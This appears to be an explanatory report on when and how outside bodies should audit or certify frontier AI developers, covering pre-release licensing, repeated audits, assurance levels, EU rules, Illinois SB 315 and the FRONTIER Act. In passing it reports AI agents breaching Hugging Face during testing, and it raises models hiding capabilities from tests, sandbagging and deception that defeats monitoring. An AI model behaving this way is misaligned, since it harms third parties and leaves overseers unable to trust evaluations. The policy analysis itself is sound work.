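# When to certify AI developers' safety: the timing and incentives of independent audits

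## What safety certification is and why its date matters

Safety certification of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer is a formal statement by an outside body that the developer, or a model it has built, meets a stated safety standard. Customers, regulators, insurers and courts may rely on it without repeating the assessment. Most of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a small number of companies train at great expense and offer to the public.

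Policymakers have begun to call for outside checks at different times. Illinois has passed a bill, S.B. 315, that requires annual independent audits of frontier models, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. A federal executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for the period before release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The date matters because waiting provides more evidence about a model but leaves less chance to prevent harm.

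### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it will help a user write malicious software. An audit is broader, with an independent examiner comparing a developer's claims, systems or practices with stated criteria, using documents, logs and interviews as well as evaluations. Certification follows when a third party states the result in its own name. *What is certification?* (2021), from IAF, a former association of accreditation bodies, defines it, following the international standard ISO/IEC 17000, as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons". A note to the standard's 2020 edition, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, adds that such a statement does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

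In practice people use these words loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group in Washington, uses "third-party assessment" for all of them in its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). But a certifier who finds a fault has to grant or refuse the certificate, whereas an evaluator who finds one can deliver a report that nobody acts on. Miranda Bogen, who directs the group's AI Governance Lab, told an interviewer that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools to back them, Broadband Breakfast reported.

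A safety check may examine a model, a company's practices, or the company's claims about itself. To check a model, auditors mostly test its behaviour. To check practices, such as who has the authority to stop a release, how the company guards its models against theft, and how it responds to incidents, they need internal records and frank conversations with staff. Checking whether a particular claim is true is called verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should cover all three, because a company can cause harm with a model that no customer ever uses. It also argues that verification alone has little value, because a company that claims only to have thought about safety will pass easily.

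Access to practices is the hardest to obtain. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four research organisations would work with it as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

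Proposals to certify AI predate today's frontier models. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) reviewed seven programmes and proposals, including a European Commission white paper, a Maltese government scheme and a Finnish civics course. They sorted these into self-certification of AI systems and third-party certification of systems, individuals and organisations. They judged that certificates for organisations could be accurate, because auditors could borrow established methods, but that self-certification had an obvious conflict of interest. There were hardly any results to study. Malta's scheme, for example, had launched in summer 2020 and had not yet received an application.

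Cihon and colleagues looked to other fields for evidence that certificates change behaviour. Studies of ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, found that certification was correlated with real environmental practices, and those practices with better environmental performance. The same correlations would appear if well-run firms were simply more likely to apply. Cihon and colleagues also drew two recommendations relevant to timing from the management literature, that assessment should be continuous rather than one-off and that assessors should collect their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents.

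### The possible dates of a check

Training on large amounts of data gives a model most of its abilities. Developers then train it further and add safeguards to shape how it behaves. Staff often use the model before customers do, a step known as internal deployment. An outside body could carry out its check at any of six points.

| Date of the check | Evidence that exists by then | What the developer can still change |
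|---|---|---|
| Before training | Training plans, security arrangements, safety policies, the record of earlier models | Whether to train the model at all, the data, the size of the training run |
| After training, before internal deployment | The trained model, saved versions from earlier in training, first test results | Further training, safeguards, which staff and internal systems may use the model |
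| Before release | Fuller tests with safeguards switched on, logs of use by staff | Safeguards, permitted uses, the release date, whether to release |
| During limited release | Behaviour with a small group of outside users, their complaints, early attempts at misuse | The size of the group, safeguards, withdrawal at fairly low cost |
| On a schedule | The company's conduct across several models, incidents and promises | Procedures, staffing, security, the handling of current and future models |
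| After an incident | The harm itself, logs, what the company knew and when | Repair or withdrawal, compensation, future practice, but not the harm already done |

A check before training makes the most sense when a model or its data would be dangerous just by existing. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024) mention sensitive biometric data and model theft as reasons to step in this early. At that point, an examiner has only the developer's plans and track record as evidence.

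Once training is under way, assessors can examine much more, if the developer allows it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's assessors receive saved versions of models, source code and training data, and that one of them, Apollo Research, will study models the company has not yet released. Another, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers, working just before release, found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. But a check just before release can come too late for harm that begins inside the company, such as the theft of a model or damage done by an internal system.

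Limited release provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot, because real users try things testers did not think of. It also exposes those users, and anyone they affect, to any dangers the earlier tests missed.

Scheduled audits follow the company's calendar rather than the life of any one model. Brundage and colleagues would match the interval to how quickly things change. Governance, safety culture and security would get a deep review once or twice a year; a major training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger its own review; and software would continuously monitor live systems for changes in behaviour. They reason that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so they would also attach conditions to each certificate, such as the model version and its safety settings, and downgrade it when those conditions no longer hold. There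 is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

After an incident, an examiner knows which failure to look for. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI because its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state's attorney general alleged that the breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reported. If a court establishes that pattern, it will have evidence about OpenAI's practices that was not available before the incidents.

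### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

A regulator can write a rule about one stage of a model's life and examine compliance at a later one. Gillis and colleagues call the first choice "rule timing" and the second "scrutiny timing". They divide a model's life into three stages: before training, between training and deployment, and after deployment. Because a regulator can't examine conduct before it happens, only six of the nine possible pairings of rule timing and scrutiny timing make sense.

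In their example, a lender trains a model to decide on loan applications, and a regulator worries about risky loans. The regulator could adopt a rule that the trained model must not approve too many risky borrowers. It could enforce the rule by running the model on test applicants before the lender uses it, or it could wait until an unusual number of borrowers default and then examine whether the model was reasonable when the lender built it. The rule is the same in both cases, and only the date of the examination differs. A limit on defaults would be a different and cruder rule, because a recession could put a careful lender in breach of it.

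The lender uses training data τ to choose a decision policy f. The state of the world θ, which covers who applies and how the economy fares, then determines the lender's profit Π_θ(f) and the regulator's measure of success U_θ(f). A rule about the trained model restricts f based on τ, both of which exist before deployment, whereas a rule about outcomes restricts results that also depend on luck, because the lender does not control θ.

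If examination took no resources, rules about the trained model, with a check before deployment, would generally do best in this framework. But examination does take resources, and a regulator with few staff may prefer to examine only when outcomes look bad. In theory, penalties for outcomes could be enough on their own. A fine of Π_θ(f) − U_θ(f) would leave the lender with U_θ(f), so it would want what the regulator wants. This fails if the firm cannot pay the fine or if nobody can measure that difference, and both could well happen in a large AI disaster.

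Gillis and colleagues point out that American car regulation combines the two dates, with approval of a car model before production, then inspections and recalls once people drive it. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, authorities may also check an AI system already in use against duties that applied at any earlier stage.

The fit with frontier AI is imperfect. A lending model has one task and a short list of outcomes to measure, whereas people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks. Gillis and colleagues also leave open how often to audit a firm, and they concede that repeated small-scale testing blurs the line between development and deployment. Internal deployment is hard to classify for this reason, since a company may already have used a model to write its software for three months before releasing it to the public.

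### Experience goods and credence goods

Economists distinguish goods by when the buyer learns their quality. The buyer of an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, learns its quality only by using it. The quality of a credence good stays unclear even after use. For example, a driver who has paid for a new gearbox may never know whether the old one needed replacing. Cihon and colleagues apply a slightly looser version of this idea to AI. Outsiders can detect what they call "credence attributes", such as fairness or security against rare threats, only from trends over many observations or at great cost. They add "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot detect without inside information, such as whether a developer tested its system rigorously before deployment.

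Customers can judge much of an AI model's quality by using it. A programmer finds out within a week whether it writes usable code. Use also reveals part of a model's safety, including common errors and popular forms of misuse that tests did not anticipate. But other aspects of safety are harder to judge this way. Serious failures are rare, so a customer may use a model with a dangerous flaw for years without trouble. The harm may fall on third parties, as it did when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and the customer's own experience doesn't reveal it. The developer may also change the model or its safeguards after release, so last year's experience was with a somewhat different product.

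These features are reasons to check at different times. Where use reveals quality, there is a case for waiting. Where no single user sees enough to judge, someone has to collect observations from many users, which also takes time. But waiting does not help an auditor judge how much care a developer took in private. That requires access, ideally while records are fresh and staff remember what happened. Examiners also lack settled methods, whatever the date. CDT notes that it is hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, or to foresee how people will use a system. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are changing faster than the methods.

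### Errors and incentives

A false pass occurs when an examiner certifies an unsafe product, and a false fail occurs when the examiner refuses a safe one. Even a careful examiner can give a false pass, because a product may meet every criterion while the criteria overlook the real danger. Cihon and colleagues treat this failure separately from inaccurate assessment. Early checks risk both errors because there is little evidence to examine, and a modest number of tests reveals little about rare failures.

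Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when others cannot observe the care taken. A developer that has passed its only check might cut the team that monitors the model afterwards, and customers would not notice. Adverse selection occurs when an arrangement tends to attract participants who are worse than they appear. A lenient voluntary certificate appeals most to developers whose reputation alone would persuade no one. Brundage and colleagues see a related problem in markets without audits, where careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones while spending less.

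The participation condition is met when a developer or certifier expects to gain more by taking part than by staying out. Cihon and colleagues warn that burdensome assessments can drive away applicants who would have passed. Certifiers may also be deterred, because the work needs scarce experts and they may share the blame if a model they approved fails.

The four main proposals are to certify each model before its release, to audit the developer repeatedly regardless of its release dates, to offer legal protection to developers who volunteer for certification, and to leave courts and insurers to judge safety after release. Their supporters disagree on six questions: how much anyone can know about safety before release, how the date of a check changes a developer's effort, whether checks before release and remedies after it work better together, whether certifiers stay honest when developers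 pay them, whether competent certifiers will take part at all, and how the timing affects competition and release dates.

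## The case for certification before release

The case for certification before release rests on harms that nobody can undo. A carmaker can recall a car with bad brakes, but withdrawing a model after it has helped someone build a biological weapon does nothing for the victims. Supporters conclude that someone other than the developer must be satisfied that a model is safe before the public can use it, with the burden of proof on the developer. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, collected public comments on how to hold AI developers to account. Its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) quotes three advocacy groups, which wrote that "companies should have to prove their AI offerings are not harmful".

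The usual model for certification before release is drug regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, cites a liquid strep-throat drug that an American company sold in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. The drug was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required drug companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. This example makes the case for certification look stronger than it is for AI, because a simple toxicity test would have caught the poison, and examiners of AI models have few tests that decisive.

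### An approval scheme, gate by gate

*Certified Safe* bases most of its design on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. An imaginary agency, the Federal AI Administration, would run the scheme. A Board of agency officials, independent machine-learning experts and any consultants it wanted would decide on large projects. The developer would need the agency's approval to move from each phase to the next.

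| Phase | Main documents and who writes them | What the agency or its Board decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Report of planned computing power (developer) | Whether the project is large enough to enter the scheme |
| Before training | Application for permission to train (developer) | Whether training may start |
| Training | List of safety requirements (mainly the agency); plan of tests to show that the model meets them (mainly the developer) | Whether to pause training; whether the list and the plan are good enough |
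| Showing compliance | Test results and supporting arguments (developer) | Whether the developer may deploy the model, and on what conditions |
| After deployment | Incident reports (developer); new evaluations (both) | Whether to suspend or revoke the certificate, or impose a fine |

Most projects would only have to report their computing power. Normally, only training runs of more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, would go on to further review, and no model had used that much when the proposal appeared. The agency could still require a review of a smaller model with an unusual design.

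To get permission to train a model, a developer would describe the model, its data and its intended uses, give a timetable, set out safety measures, and show that its data centres could resist theft. It would also forecast the model's abilities at several points during training. The agency would examine these forecasts most closely, because they determine how much protection the training run needs. A developer that overestimated the model's abilities would pay for unnecessary security, while one that underestimated them would risk having the Board halt training when saved versions of the model outperformed the forecasts.

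The agency would save time by drawing up its requirements while the model was training. Each requirement should have a test that can show whether the model meets it. Aviation rules, for example, require that a twin-engined airliner that has reached 400 feet after take-off be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent, and a test flight can show whether it can.

After training, the developer would run the planned tests and use the results to argue that the model met every requirement. The agency would have full access to the model and would repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones. If the evidence fell short, the Board could ask for more. If the model could not meet a requirement, the developer would have to change it and repeat many of the tests, or accept a narrower set of uses. The final certificate would list the permitted uses, and all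 others would be illegal. Use by the developer's own staff would also need permission, because it counts as deployment.

After certification, the agency and the developer would keep testing the model with the latest techniques, and inspectors would check that the developer was meeting the certificate's conditions. These checks would take the place of a fixed expiry date.

The scheme shows that gates can fit the stages developers already go through, but it is weaker on what the gates should test. *Certified Safe* does not propose a list of requirements, and it acknowledges that very specific ones could miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety. Aviation regulators have had decades of flights and accidents to learn from, yet the FAA still had to ground the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024 after certifying it. *Certified Safe* also acknowledges that a developer might fake results or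 release a different model from the one it submitted.

### Mandatory vetting in the United States

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a shorter and more recent proposal from the Washington think tank Third Way, argues that any company should have to pass an independent evaluation before releasing a frontier model in the United States. The evaluation would determine only whether the model is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Evaluators would consult the intelligence agencies, publish as much of their reasoning as they could, and continue their work after release. Decisions to block or release a model would have time limits and be reversible where possible. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access before everyone else.

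Sexton suggests two possible certifiers. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that already tests models when developers volunteer them. Its budget is $15 million, which Sexton wants raised to at least $100 million a year. The other is independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that the government would license. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but the White House could influence its decisions. IVOs would be more independent of politics, but the companies they audit would pay them.

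The FRONTIER Act would create IVOs and require any that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. But Sexton points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. His own memo doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how many days a review may take.

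### The argument for starting before development

Some supporters think a check just before release comes too late. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives several reasons. Dangerous abilities may emerge only in use, or after someone modifies the model, and researchers have removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. A capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. A company might also build a dangerous model, decide not to release it, and have it stolen. The think tank wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, and to demand safety guarantees before development starts.

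Not all of these reasons support certifying earlier. If dangerous abilities emerge only in use, an examiner with only a training plan will know even less about them than one who can test the finished model. Theft and harm inside the company are better reasons for an earlier date. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, for instance, happened during an internal test. SaferAI, a French non-profit, told NTIA that most risk assessment should take place before training, partly because models can be dangerous while they train. *Certified Safe* would accept requiring approval before release at first, and before training later, once models become more attractive to thieves.

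### What the EU asks of outside evaluators

The European Union now requires outside evaluation, but not a licence. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet the safety duties in the EU's AI Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign must report a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, before placing the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They do not have to wait for the Office's approval.

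Under Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators assess the model for "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access evaluators should get, including to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need relevant technical expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

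A developer may skip the outside evaluation if its model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explained the first exception with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the company demonstrates that Opus is safe, it can rely on that work for Sonnet as long as it applies similar safeguards. This saves effort on models that really are alike. The second exception is riskier, because a shortage of evaluators would let a new and more capable model reach the market with no outside evaluation.

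The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set of questions covered independent external evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

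On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the Commission said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models during testing. By December it was considering formal investigations of both companies but had sent only requests for information, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg. In Gillis and colleagues' terms, the EU has a rule about conduct before release but mostly examines compliance afterwards.

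### The US restriction on Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government took two Anthropic models off the market, although the country had no licensing law. One was Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the other was Fable 5, a version for the general public with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had all helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

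On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it, under export-control powers, to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers that day. The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the warning had come from Amazon.

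Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without a jailbreak. In late June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". In a letter to Anthropic reported by the Financial Times, he said the company had agreed to detect and address security risks.

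Both the company and its would-be regulators saw the episode as a reason to legislate. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. It added that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. Sexton notes that the order did not follow a systematic evaluation, that officials took no similar action against GPT-5.5, and that they never explained what had made Fable safe enough to return. He argues that the White House can already veto releases in practice, and that a law would make the veto more predictable.

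One could also draw the opposite lesson, that officials with the power to stop a release will sometimes use it badly. Sexton accepts this as a danger of giving the decision to CAISI. After the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the company said that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

The episode is weak evidence on whether certification prevents harm, because the government did not publish its evidence. It does show that extensive testing before launch had not settled how much resistance to jailbreaks was enough. Anthropic believes that no developer can yet block every jailbreak, so a certifier would have to choose how much vulnerability to tolerate and justify that choice.

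### Permission slips and moats

In *Certified Uncertain*, an essay for the Committee for Justice, a legal advocacy group in Washington, Depp argues that governments should not turn a snapshot of a model into a "permission slip", because no finite set of tests can show how the model will behave with every user, tool and later update. He cites the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which outside experts spent six days on site and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts but reached only preliminary conclusions. He says much of what people need to know about safety comes from use and from competition between firms that try different safeguards.

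Depp also fears that a developer could advertise a certificate as proof of safety, and that a court might treat it as a reason to dismiss an injured person's claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred state-law claims against its approved design and labelling. Depp would have developers keep testing after release and publish a reasoned case for the safety of each use, which customers, insurers and competing auditors could challenge.

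*Certified Safe* asks developers for much the same reasoned case and also calls for testing to continue after release. The disagreement is over whether anyone should have the power to block a release. Depp's reliance on trial and error is reasonable where people can recover from the errors, but much less so for a biological attack, which is the kind of harm that supporters of licensing have in mind. His worry about lawsuits is easier to address, because Congress could require approval and also state that approval is no defence in court.

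The other main objection is that licensing protects large companies. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, warned NTIA of a "regulatory moat". The International Center for Law and Economics added that waiting for permission could delay even corrections to models already in use. OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety were among the supporters of licensing for the most capable future models. OpenAI's support could reflect a wish to keep out competitors or a sincere fear of its own technology.

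Supporters reply that certification requirements would apply only to the largest developers. Training a leading model already cost about $100 million in 2024, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would spare most start-ups. But the threshold will soon go out of date, because improving methods make smaller models more capable. *Certified Safe* notes that a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Regulators would have to lower the threshold and include smaller companies, or keep it and miss capable models.

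Fixed deadlines would limit delay. The 1938 drug law gave the regulator 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. The voluntary framework in the executive order of 2 June 2026 allows up to 30 days of government access to a model. A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. The deadline doesn't help the developer if missing it counts as refusal, but if it counts as approval, an overworked agency will let through models it has not properly examined.

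Staged release addresses part of Depp's complaint about snapshots, because examiners see some real use before they decide on wider release. Anthropic first offered Mythos only to selected partners so they could secure important software. This approach works only while the developer controls access. A company cannot recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download, so the whole decision has to come before release.

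## The case for repeated audits of the developer

Supporters of repeated audits think that even a careful decision at release covers too little of what a developer does. A company trains models it never sells, lets its staff use unreleased models, and stores all of them on computers that thieves want to break into. A manager can also weaken a safety procedure when no release is due. Supporters would examine the company itself, on a schedule or continuously, and treat each model as one piece of evidence about how the company manages risk.

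Brundage and colleagues set out the fullest version of this view in January 2026. Several of them work for organisations that assess frontier models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the answer. Their proposal is still unusually specific about what auditors would look at, for how long, and what they could conclude.

### What an audit of one model can miss

The main risk described in the proposal is an "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company. An auditor can most easily make this error by examining only the best-behaved model. A developer also keeps earlier saved versions, previews for business partners, models adjusted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Any of these may be more dangerous than the flagship model.

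A model can become riskier after an audit if the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still do harm inside software that lets it take many actions over a long period. An auditor who finds good security around the public product has learned little about the security of the files behind it. At least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen, and someone who steals a model can run it without the company's safeguards.

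To avoid these errors, auditors would study the company's hardware and governance as well as its models. Large training runs need a great deal of computing power, so unexplained computing time may point to an undisclosed model, or just to bad record-keeping. Interviews about governance show who wrote the company's documents and under what pressure, which helps an auditor decide how far to trust them.

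Auditors would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. These audits would cover more than the ones lawmakers in Illinois or Congress have in mind, which deal with catastrophes.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues would label each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means that the auditor has seen more and taken less on trust, not that the company is safer. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The cost estimates in the table are very uncertain.

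| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of several versions of a model from outside, with some safeguards switched off; a few internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use and past incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
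| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring system itself, or tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; physical inspections at short notice; several audit teams with full access | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

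At AAL-1, an auditor mostly tests one system and accepts what the company says about the rest. After three weeks, the auditor might report finding no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion would soon be out of date, and readers could infer little from it about the company as a whole. Some outside assessments already reach this level.

At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's own tests, read the records of release decisions, and ask staff whether people follow the written policy. The auditor would also check that the tested model is the one customers use, and look for signs that it had performed badly on purpose. These checks should catch sloppiness and selective reporting of good results, but probably not a company determined to deceive, because the auditor assumes that the sampled areas resemble the rest.

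Under AAL-3, auditors would stay for several years instead of carrying out a single engagement, and would review major training runs and releases as they happened. People who believed that the company would cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on the result when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is meant for those sceptics and borrows from arms control. Inspectors would make surprise visits, offer rewards to whistleblowers, and destroy samples of hardware to check for tampering. The proposal suggests that the United States and China might one day need such audits to check that each was keeping an agreement on AI safety.

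Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of 2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and the proposal's tentative date of 2027 for both depends on heavy investment. So nobody yet knows how to carry out in full the most attractive form of repeated auditing, in which an outsider sees every important decision as the company makes it.

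### Keeping a conclusion current

A certificate would last only while its conditions held, so the company would have to keep an up-to-date record of them. Suppose one condition is that a filter blocks requests for help with malicious software, and the company loosens the filter because programmers complain. Monitoring software would log the change and alert the auditor. The certificate would then carry a warning or drop to a lower status until someone had reviewed the change. A simpler alternative is to give every certificate an expiry date.

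The company would also have to tell the auditor about changes it was planning. Aviation organisations must similarly apply to amend their certificate if a change means they no longer meet its conditions. But AI companies change their products much more often, and a model's behaviour may shift too gradually for anyone to say when it changed. A very sensitive monitor would trigger constant suspensions of certificates, while an insensitive one would miss changes that matter.

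These audits require companies to show outsiders their secrets. Companies could limit the risk of leaks by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored laptops, as businesses already do when they let a possible buyer inspect their records. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, a practice the proposal takes from accounting.

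### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require an outside audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

In its engrossed text, a late but not final version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a "frontier AI framework", its own rules for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

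Every year, the company must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company may require the auditor to read the material at its offices and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

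A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Even for the smallest company the law covers, the first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect these penalties, and the auditor cannot stop a release.

A bigger weakness is that the auditor compares the company's conduct with a framework the company wrote. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including security, dangerous capabilities and internal use, but does not specify how strict the rules must be. A developer with modest rules could pass easily, which is the problem Brundage and colleagues saw in checking claims alone. But a company that has published a strict rule cannot drop it quietly, because it must publish any material change to its framework within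 30 days and justify it.

A legal duty may also affect how companies treat auditors. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, and that assessors may then find it harder to win the cooperation they need for deeper changes.

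### The FRONTIER Act and its earlier draft

Congress is considering a bill that would also require a check of whether a company's rules are good enough. The idea first appeared in a June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Under the draft, every large frontier developer would have hired a licensed IVO to check it twice a year, ArcaMax reported. The IVO would have judged whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate, and would have reported to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

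The sponsors introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as a separate bill on 23 July. It would require all large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they had followed their frameworks. Only the very largest would also need a second kind of auditor, an IVO. A developer is very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

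| Measure | First check | Frequency | What the auditor judges | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2028 | Yearly | Whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Within a year of enactment | Yearly | Whether the company has followed its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
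| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Within a year of the first licence for an IVO with room for the work | Ongoing, with reports at least every six months | Whether the framework and the company's practices reduce catastrophic risk enough | The same penalties, and possible suspension of a model if the risk is imminent |

An IVO would send each report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether the plan was adequate. The bill leaves the question of when a fix is compulsory to later regulations. If a catastrophe were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Breaking such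 an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day.

The IVO's standard is hard to apply. The bill treats a company's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. The bill gives no method for this, although each IVO would have to submit its methods for approval when it applied for a licence. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, considers this flexibility a strength because the methods can change as models do. But it could also let two competent auditors reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

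In September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed H.R. 9925 as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote that month. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The bill would also prevent states from imposing their own audit, disclosure and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law among those the bill targets. If Congress passed the bill late in 2027, the Illinois audit requirement could end before the first audit took place, and developers might not need a federal audit until late 2028.

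### Disclosure in California and New York

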